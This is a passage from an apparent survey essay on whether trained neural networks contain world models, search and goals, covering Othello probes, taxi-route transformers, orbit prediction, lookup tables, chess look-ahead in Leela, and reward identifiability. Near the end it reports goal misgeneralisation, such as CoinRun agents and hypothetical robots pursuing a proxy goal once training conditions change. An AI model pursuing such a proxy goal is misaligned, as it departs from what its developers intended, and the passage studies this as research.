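In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules. For example, one such machine alternates between states A and B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, because its temperature and surroundings never stay exactly the same. If we define A as the rock's state in the first or third second, and B as its state in the second or fourth, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does.

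David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also match what the computation would have done under other conditions. A machine with inputs has rules for the inputs it didn't receive, and Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would have done with them. Chalmers found this requirement too weak for machines without inputs, since any object with a clock and a dial could meet it, so he also required each part of a complex computational state to correspond to a separate part of the object.

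Researchers already apply Chalmers's point about what would have happened otherwise when they test neural networks. As in He's experiment with binary digits, they take the activations that supposedly hold one of an algorithm's variables, copy them from one run into another, and check the output. Since a variable may be spread over many units, they first use an *alignment map* to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.

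Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these tests become trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- every layer can produce every output, given suitable activations;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
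- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which it passes every test of this kind. Each layer still contains the whole input, so the map can in effect identify the input and select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but the experiments do. In one task, a network has to classify whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers trained alignment maps to make the tests succeed, and with the most complex map, even a network with random weights passed more than 80% of them. In another task, a language model has to continue sentences like "Ann and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave the book to" with the right name. Only the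 two larger of four models learned to do this. Yet complex maps aligned an algorithm for the task almost perfectly with versions of all four models that had random weights.

In practice, the maps had limits. For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, even the complex map stayed near 50%, probably because it was not complex enough. The map also mostly failed when the test used names that were not in its training data. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained language model.

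### The encrypted map

Suppose the taxi network stores a detailed street map, encrypted with a 128-bit key that the network does not have. Almost certainly only one key turns the file into a sensible map, so in principle the file determines the streets. But trying every key at a rate of a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years, so the network contains the information but cannot use it for driving.

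A decoder with the key built in would recover the map perfectly, but this would not show that the network has a usable map, since the decoder supplies what makes it usable. Richens and colleagues point out that fitted decoders leave it similarly unclear whether the model is in the agent, the decoder or both together.

One remedy is to allow only decoders that are simple or need little compute, which rules out the useless file. But suppose the network has the key and decrypts the file before each turn. A simple decoder would still recover nothing from the file, although the network depends on it. It would have to be applied to the later activations, where the decrypted streets appear.

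Another remedy is to require causal use. Altering the file changes the routes if the network can decrypt it and has no effect on them if it can't. This handles both cases correctly, but Sutter's results show that a causal test also needs a limit on the alignment map.

A footnote in *General agents contain world models* warns that such tests risk circular reasoning. An agent that responds correctly to every edit of its supposed model performs well across many altered worlds, and the earlier theorem on changed environments shows that any such agent has a causal model. So anyone who assumes correct responses to prove that a model exists has assumed roughly what they set out to prove. This is a good objection to using correct responses as a premise, but it has less force against an experiment that measures the responses and could find them wrong.

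We can also judge an attributed model by what it predicts. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic standard under which an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. The complex alignment maps do poorly by this standard when the names are new. If we say that the taxi network has an encrypted map but we have no key, we can't use that claim to predict anything about its routes.

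The recovery theorem avoids the triviality objection in a different way. Its procedure is the same for every agent and environment that the theorem covers, and its only input is the policy. Because nobody fits the procedure to the answer, it can't supply the information about the environment itself. If an agent's choices don't depend on how often a door opens, the procedure's estimate won't either. The theorem's conclusion is therefore informative, even though it doesn't distinguish between mechanisms. It is false of a rock, of a sluice gate that never opens, and of many agents that care only about the next state.

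### The board inside Othello networks

Experiments on the board game Othello provide the best-known evidence for the claims about decoding and editing. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

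The network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

They then trained decoders, known as *probes*, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. A two-layer probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%.

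The linear probes failed because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same network were up to 99.6% accurate. Converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts. A rule that allows only simple decoders therefore also has to specify which descriptions of the world to try.

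To test whether the network uses this board representation to predict moves, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe gave a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

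Sutter and colleagues' result weakens this evidence only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues trained their probes to read the board and only afterwards used them to make edits, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the edits succeed. The Othello probes also failed on an untrained network, as a good test should.

Most of this concerns the current state rather than transitions. But Nanda and colleagues also decoded which discs the latest move had flipped, and removing that signal for one disc changed the predicted moves roughly as expected, with average errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. This is some evidence that the network represents what a move does to the board.

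The board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, either. From about halfway through a game, the network sometimes worked out the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so the network may use several methods at once.

Other networks learn similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that their board features were highly similar. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two versions of the game at once. In one pair, the versions differed only in the names of the squares. The directions that encoded the board in the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, about the level expected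 by chance. Rotating one set of directions to best match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, while random directions fitted the same way reached 0.68. A rotation is a much simpler recoding than Nayebi's corollary guarantees. But both versions shared one network, so this result doesn't show that separately trained networks differ only by a rotation.

The Othello networks neither confirm nor contradict the recovery theorem, because they predict moves and have no goals. But they provide evidence for claims about a network's internals that aren't part of the theorem.

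### Taxi routes and the limits of next-step accuracy

A network can score nearly perfectly and have a decodable state but still lack a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks.

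The researchers tested whether the networks treated an intersection as the same place regardless of the taxi's route there. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location decoded correctly | Same place treated as the same | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
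|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes for at least 96% of new start-destination pairs. The failures after detours suggest that a network trained on shortest routes fails to track its position after an unusual path. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks, and it contained streets with impossible orientations. When they added random errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors can't explain the result.

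The same study includes a small selection theorem. If a network allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence, it allows exactly the legal sequences. But near-perfect next-step accuracy doesn't guarantee a near-perfect model. In a game where players add discs to seven columns until each holds 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random has only legal options in more than 99% of positions. Two positions that differ only in whether the first column holds 10 discs or 990 allow the same next ten moves, so it takes eleven discs in that column to tell them apart.

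None of the taxi networks was exactly right, so they don't contradict this theorem. They don't contradict the recovery theorem either. To do that, a network would have to succeed at the required multi-step goals while making choices that implied a wrong map. On real streets, each legal turn has only one possible result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the theorem's error bound is zero. A single wrong street in such a network's implied map would therefore refute the theorem. But the taxi networks received only one destination at a time, which is a goal of depth 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth.

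The comparison between training sets does fit the idea that training on a wider range of situations produces a better model. Othello networks showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on 80% of about 140,000 human tournament games. It almost never treated two move sequences that led to the same board alike, while the network trained on random games did so 98% of the time. When one move in ten was replaced, the tournament network completed 5% of its games legally and the random-game network completed 97%. The tournament games were less varied but also far fewer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

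### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in positions it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, with no term for distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

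This method studies how a network learns new tasks instead of decoding its activations. In the Othello version, the researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network on a few examples and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different answers, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

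The networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. One network that learned to draw the board often got discs wrong, yet its incorrect board had the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. This is compatible with accurate probes, because a network can represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it when learning something else.

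The orbit network does not contradict any of the theorems either. It takes no actions, and predicting an undisturbed orbit doesn't require representing forces. Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained why the orbits had that shape. Predicting the effect of adding a second star would require representing forces, but the training data included no such cases.

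*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Using a simplified set of orbits, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates directly, added noise during training and varied how many past positions they could use.

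A transformer limited to the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly in linear form (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). For a transformer given 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. This second network also predicted further ahead with smaller errors. Two networks trained for the same task can therefore represent it through different quantities, and the more Newtonian one does not necessarily perform better.

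The comparison only makes sense if the probe is limited. In these simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input, so an unrestricted probe could calculate it from either network. Liu and colleagues also used only probes and didn't edit the force inside a network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They only speculate that the network with force variables would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

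The experiments on Othello, taxis and orbits do not show whether any of these networks plans. A network can find legal moves or extend an orbit without comparing alternatives. The taxi network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points, but it could have done so by comparing routes or by following learned rules about which way to turn.

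## Whether a capable network must search

A *lookup-table policy* is the extreme case of following stored rules instead of comparing alternatives. It pairs each input on a list with an action and uses a default action for every other input. If a table can do whatever a planner can do, good performance alone cannot show that a network searches.

### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described such a table for conversation. Programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a person types a line, the machine picks a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with its next line. The machine has a sensible answer to anything anyone could type in that hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every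 reply in advance, including any clever puns.

Nobody could build this machine, and Block considers that objection. There might be 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. But the objection does apply to predictions about trained networks, because a network has to fit on a computer.

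Tables become impossibly large for much smaller tasks too. An agent that can make 10 different observations at each of 20 steps can have 10^20 different histories, and the table needs a row for each. At one byte per row, it would fill 100 million terabytes, and each further step multiplies the size by ten. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers would also need 10^20 rows, though a few lines of code can add them.

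The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion. One could therefore define intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without it. Block points out that anyone who adopts this definition concedes his point that behaviour is not enough, because the definition adds a condition on internal processing. A selection theorem that limits a policy's size also assumes something beyond behaviour, although the extra premise is mild.

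Scott Garrabrant, whose question started this line of research, doesn't count a giant table as a direct counterexample, because it may take an agent to fill one in. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to pick out the right one. His longer conjecture is therefore that the agent-like architecture must be in the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to our attention.

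Garrabrant wanted a definition of agent-like architecture broad enough to include evolution. If it also includes gradient descent, every trained network has something agent-like in its history. The conjecture would then be true of trained networks even if none of them ever searched, which would make it less useful.

### Excluding tables by their size

A limit on program length can exclude tables outright. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* counts a program as a table if it stores some representation of every input and output, however well compressed. Suppose a program answers D test questions correctly, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A table would need 2D distinct entries, and it takes at least log₂(2D) bits per entry on average to tell them apart. The table's length is therefore at least

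$$L_{\min} = 2D \log_2(2D) \text{ bits}$$

For D = 502, this is just over 10,000 bits, so a program of 10,000 bits that passes all 502 tests cannot be a table. The bound is lower when many inputs share an output, because the table can use short codes for common entries. A tester can therefore exclude a table sooner by asking questions with varied answers.

A program that isn't just a lookup table may still contain one. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by finding the digit with arithmetic and looking up its square in a list of ten. Given 347, it would take the 7 and find 49. This program works for numbers of any length, so it has captured something about the task, but it doesn't plan. Programs that aren't lookup tables vary widely, and most of them don't search.

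Altair's *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* uses a length limit in a more ambitious proposal. It starts with a class of policies and a varied class of environments. Without that variety, a simple trick may be enough. For example, if every environment were a maze without loops, keeping to the left wall would solve them all.

The proposal then discards every policy that performs too poorly or has too long a description. It also assumes a score for agent structure, which might be 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values. The hoped-for theorem is that every remaining policy π satisfies

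$$\text{structure}(\pi) \ge g(T, \varepsilon, L)$$

where T is how long the policy has run, ε is how far its performance may fall short of the ideal, and L is the maximum length of its description. The guaranteed structure g should approach 1 as T rises and as ε and L fall. Over longer runs, agents should pull ahead of policies that rely on rules of thumb. A stricter performance requirement should eliminate more of the rules of thumb, and a shorter permitted length should eliminate tables. L can't fall below the length of an actual agent, or there would be no good policies left.

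This is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. For instance, nobody has said how to calculate the structure score. The inequality is also trivially true if g is always zero. Altair allows that some policies might approach perfect performance with no agent structure, or that the answer might depend on the order of the limits.

### Excluding tables by letting the environment grow

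Altair also suggests excluding tables by enlarging the class of environments. In a single finite environment, a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, so no score there can rule out a table. But every table has a finite number of rows, so once the environment contains enough new starting points and goals, the table must take its default action for nearly all of them.

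To make this precise, take a sequence of ever larger environments, each containing the previous one. Let V_n(π) be the sum of a policy's success probabilities over all combinations of starting state and goal in the nth environment. Suppose a table has rows for C of these combinations, and let d be the policy that always takes the table's default action. Then

$$V_n(\text{table}) \le C + V_n(d)$$

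C stays the same as the environment grows, so a policy whose total success grows faster than every constant policy's can't be a table.

A conclusion about the policy's internals again requires an assumption about them. Suppose the policy runs on a finite automaton that reads its input one symbol at a time and takes the action attached to the state where it stops. If the policy isn't a table, it takes at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each. For each of these actions, some of the inputs are longer than the number of states, so the automaton must revisit a state while reading them, which creates a loop on the way to that action. The proof counts these as two distinct loops, although both can run around the same ring of states and stop at different points. A table's automaton has a loop only for its default action.

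A robot that must alternate its left and right legs shows how little this implies. Its goals are markers one step away, two steps away, three steps away and so on. A robot that always moves its left leg reaches only the first marker. One that follows a table of 1,000 steps reaches about 1,000 markers, however many there are. An automaton that alternates between two states, "left" and "right", reaches them all. It meets the theorem's condition and has the required loops without predicting or comparing anything.

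Testing alone also cannot confirm the condition, because any finite record of successes could have come from a table. A tester who also knows the program's length can use the size bound to rule out such a table.

### Three places to search

A network can search at run time, within the single pass that produces an action. The search may instead have happened during training, so that the weights store its results. Researchers call this *amortised* planning. A language model can also search in text by writing out an attempt, finding a mistake and trying something else. The text serves as working memory, so each pass through the network can be fairly simple.

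Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far stored results can replace search in chess. They took 10 million games between humans and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, about 15.3 billion in total. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the highest.

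The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with other engines in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly extends promising lines of play and updates its estimate of how good they are.

| Player | Explicit search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
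|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer cannot have achieved these results by memorisation. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Its weights are also too small to hold a table of that data, since 270 million 32-bit numbers provide about half a bit per training estimate.

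However, the transformer was 412 rating points weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from, and would score roughly 9% against it. It also had a weakness one would expect from a player without a plan. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves got the top score, so it could switch between ways of winning and sometimes drew. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

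Even this player searches in a minimal sense, because it scores the moves and compares them. In one comparison, a smaller version that named a move directly solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while a version that scored moves solved 83.3%. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the larger number of training examples for scoring moves, so the comparison is only weak evidence that scoring the moves one by one matters in itself.

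The phrase "without explicit search" also doesn't rule out search inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues note that transformers might learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks with 8 or 16 layers did much better than those with 2 or 4, but 32 layers brought no further gain. Extra layers help with many computations besides search, so finding out whether the networks search requires examining their internal computations.

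### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the paper's puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should process information about the rook's move to h4 before it selects the knight's move.

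The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each one, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board into the run on the original board. Copying the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the square of the first move and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55.

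They also found that a single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, carries this information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head. Finally, a simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

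These results are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in some positions. They don't show that it compares alternative lines, which search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several move sequences and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions.

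On a sceptical interpretation, Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. A test on 1,895 composed puzzles, each with only one winning move, gives this some support. Leela found the first move in just over half of them. It solved longer forced mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates each line would normally find the longer ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning was also only about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it missed, though a player who had seen the checkmate would have been nearly certain of winning.

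A member of Jenner's team replied that these puzzles may be so difficult that Leela often picks the right first move only because it looks natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But the same researcher expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and thought look-ahead might account for only a small part of its strength. So the two sides disagree more about whether to call what Leela does an algorithm than about how much it searches.

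### Solutions that the network doesn't play

Finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict its moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran Leela's intermediate activations through its output stage to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

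Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these "forgotten" puzzles. The square of the later move was still unusually influential, and probes could still decode that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The solutions usually began with a check or a capture, and 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's later layers had learned to favor safe play.

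To test this, the researchers adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, despite some new mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target was not at fault. The network seems to have carried over a preference that makes sense in ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong.

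Even a theorem that capable networks must contain a search process would therefore not show that the search determines the network's output, because another part of the network can override its result. For the same reason, a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one.

Leela is also a special case because its network learned to predict which moves a Monte Carlo tree search would favour, using games generated by that search. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Thomas Bush and others (2025) and Taufeeque and others (2026) that identified learned planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Bush's team studied *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward without a built-in model of the game to plan with. Planning can therefore arise without a planner to copy, though this doesn't show that Sokoban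 requires it.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its language model Claude showed signs of planning when it wrote rhyming poetry. The researchers traced the computation through a simpler replacement model, which they said captures the original incompletely. Choosing a rhyme before writing the line is planning in an ordinary sense, but to meet the definition of search, the model would also have to compare possible lines by their predicted results.

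### Are language models collections of shallow circuits?

According to an argument from March 2026, language models are vast collections of shallow circuits, much like a lookup table whose entries are small programs. The argument starts from the observation that current models are very capable but don't behave like the relentless optimisers many researchers had expected.

The argument relies on the limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. GPT-3 works with lists of 12,288 numbers, and adding up that many numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds. Every operation in a layer adds a similar number of rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. A pass can do many operations in parallel, but it can't carry out a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. On this view, models solve problems by selecting and combining circuits already formed in training. This would fit the impression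 that a model stuck on a problem tries one strategy after another and makes little use of what it learned from each failure.

If this were right, developers could make a model safe by finding its bad circuits and weakening them one at a time, without worrying about a central planner that works around their changes. The argument includes an admittedly speculative guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

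Several readers objected that simple parts can produce complicated wholes. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, but enough of them combined can perform any computation, including planning. Human thought may also consist of fairly crude steps that together achieve a lot. Another reader asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds two numbers to be aligned.

Another dispute concerned how much information passes from one word to the next. In the original argument, each *token*, a word or word fragment, was a bottleneck of about ten bits. But a transformer can also read the internal activations from earlier positions, which contain far more information. This weakens the claim about memory more than the claim about depth. Activations can only feed into later layers, so a chain of steps through them still ends at the top layer. To continue the chain, the model has to write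 a token, which re-enters at the bottom layer.

Text can therefore remove the depth limit, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers can carry out thousands of passes in sequence. The argument comes with the caveat that long written reasoning might make it irrelevant. Sandmann and colleagues describe such models as policies that guide a search through possible chains of thought. Training then reinforces the chains that succeeded, which turns some of the search results into stored knowledge. A model may therefore search for an answer early in training and later produce it in a single pass.

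*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a related claim about behaviour, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people, which one could test with chess under slightly altered rules. The claim needs a measure of similarity fixed in advance, because otherwise one could explain any success by finding something similar in the data. It doesn't imply that the model contains a table, since a planner that learned its world model from common situations might also fail in rare ones.

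### Conditions that would force search

None of the results so far, including the recovery theorem, implies that a capable network must search. A size limit rules out lookup tables, and growing success requires an automaton to have loops. Researchers found look-ahead in Leela and planning in Sokoban agents by studying those particular networks, and no theorem predicted either finding. Stronger predictions would need premises about memory and time.

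Memory and time can substitute for each other. A short program with no knowledge beyond the rules could play chess perfectly by trying every line to the end, if it had practically unlimited time. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. A network that gets one pass per move therefore has to rely much more on what training stored. Altair's proposal limits the length of the program but not the computation per action, which favours search. It leaves out one of the main reasons why a trained network might use stored results instead.

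Even with a strict length limit and plenty of time, search is unnecessary if the problem has a shortcut. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows rapidly with the size of the heaps, but a short calculation on the binary digits of the heap sizes gives a winning move whenever there is one, with no need to look ahead. To prove that an agent must search, one would first have to prove that its tasks have no such shortcut.

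Proofs of this kind exist for some problems. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in generalised chess takes time that grows exponentially with board size, so no quick rule can play perfectly on every board. But their result concerns only how long the computation takes, and a program could spend that time on something other than generating and comparing plans.

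A stronger conclusion is possible if the agent can get information only by trying things out. Suppose a lock has 1,000 possible combinations and gets a new random one every day. An agent has to open it at the first attempt, but it can practise beforehand on an exact internal simulation that reports only "open" or "closed". Past combinations don't help it predict today's, and it can't tell any two untested combinations apart. In the worst case, it has to test 999 of them, so an agent that always succeeds must have searched.

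Like the lower bound for comparison sorting, this conclusion depends on an assumption about how the system gets its information. If the agent could examine the lock's mechanism, it might work out the combination directly. If the combination changed only once a year, the agent could search once and store the answer.

Most tasks lie between this lock and Nim. Chess has enough recurring patterns for a network to play at grandmaster level without explicit search, yet a search of 400 simulations raises Leela's rating by 566 points. A theorem that predicted search in such cases would have to quantify how much of each new answer the network could have stored in advance and determine whether it has time to compute the rest.

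## Why goals are less constrained than world models

An agent that searches for a lock's combination could run the same search to protect what is inside or to steal it, so knowing that a network searches doesn't tell us what goal the search serves. World models are easier to predict, because success at enough tasks in one environment determines how an agent's behaviour must reflect that environment. The same argument gives much weaker results for goals.

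### Environment, goal and policy

*General agents contain world models* relates its theorem to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from the environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and a policy. The theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the environment from the policy and the goals.

In the sticking door example, the tester told the robot what to achieve, so its choice of button was evidence about the door. If nobody had given it a goal, pressing the red button could have meant that the door rarely opens or that the robot likes red.

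The theorem's performance condition applies only when someone gives the agent a goal. Without instructions, a robot that meets the condition might stand still, recharge or leave the building, and the world model recovered from its behaviour would be equally accurate in each case.

### The asymmetry argument

The case for expecting less agreement about goals than about the world has four premises:

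1. All agents in an environment face the same transition probabilities.
2. An agent whose behaviour implied badly wrong probabilities would fail at some of the tested goals.
3. An agent's own goal affects its reward in training only through what it does there.
4. Different goals can call for the same actions throughout training and different actions afterwards.

Successful agents must agree approximately about the environment, but their goals need to agree with the reward only where training tested them. Suppose a developer trains robots to carry parcels to a loading dock that is always at the north end of the warehouse. Every successful robot has to cope with the warehouse's sticking doors. But a robot that aims to take parcels to the dock and one that aims to take them north earn the same reward until someone moves the dock. In the CoinRun experiment, a well-known case of this, agents kept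 running to the end of a level after researchers had moved the coin away from it.

The premise about wrong probabilities holds only because the theorem requires success at many goals. Harwood and colleagues showed that an agent with a single objective can be optimal and still leave its environment almost undetermined. So part of the asymmetry arises because the theorem varies the goal while keeping the environment fixed. One could instead fix the goal and vary the environment.

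After training, errors in a world model are also more likely to be corrected than errors in a goal. A robot that is wrong about a door discovers the mistake when it pushes the door, and it has a reason to correct the mistake whatever its goal is. If a robot's goal is to take parcels north and the dock moves south, it gets no such correction, because taking parcels north still achieves its goal.

### One goal in many environments

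Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that enough variety in the environment can determine an agent's goal almost completely. They represent this goal, which is distinct from the reward used in training, as a reward function that gives each state a number.

Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards always remains but is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point differ. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They call it *experimental* unidentifiability when the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little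 and pass through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one rearranged grid, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

Their procedure assumes an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state with any probability. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst ones. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If it accepts a 70% chance of the best state but refuses a 60% chance, the state's value is between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. Each new environment halves the range of possible values for every remaining state. With eight states, it takes three environments to find the best state, three more to find the worst, and another seven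 to determine the remaining values to within 0.01.

This reverses the bets about the door. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents that get a bonus for acting randomly. An observer can determine such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different rates of discounting future rewards.

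Richer training should therefore narrow the possible goals as well. If the dock moves around during training, robots that always go north will score badly. But Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, and a restricted choice of environments may reduce the ambiguity without removing it. They tested this on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best method that used a single maze, the error on the worst square still averaged more than 5.

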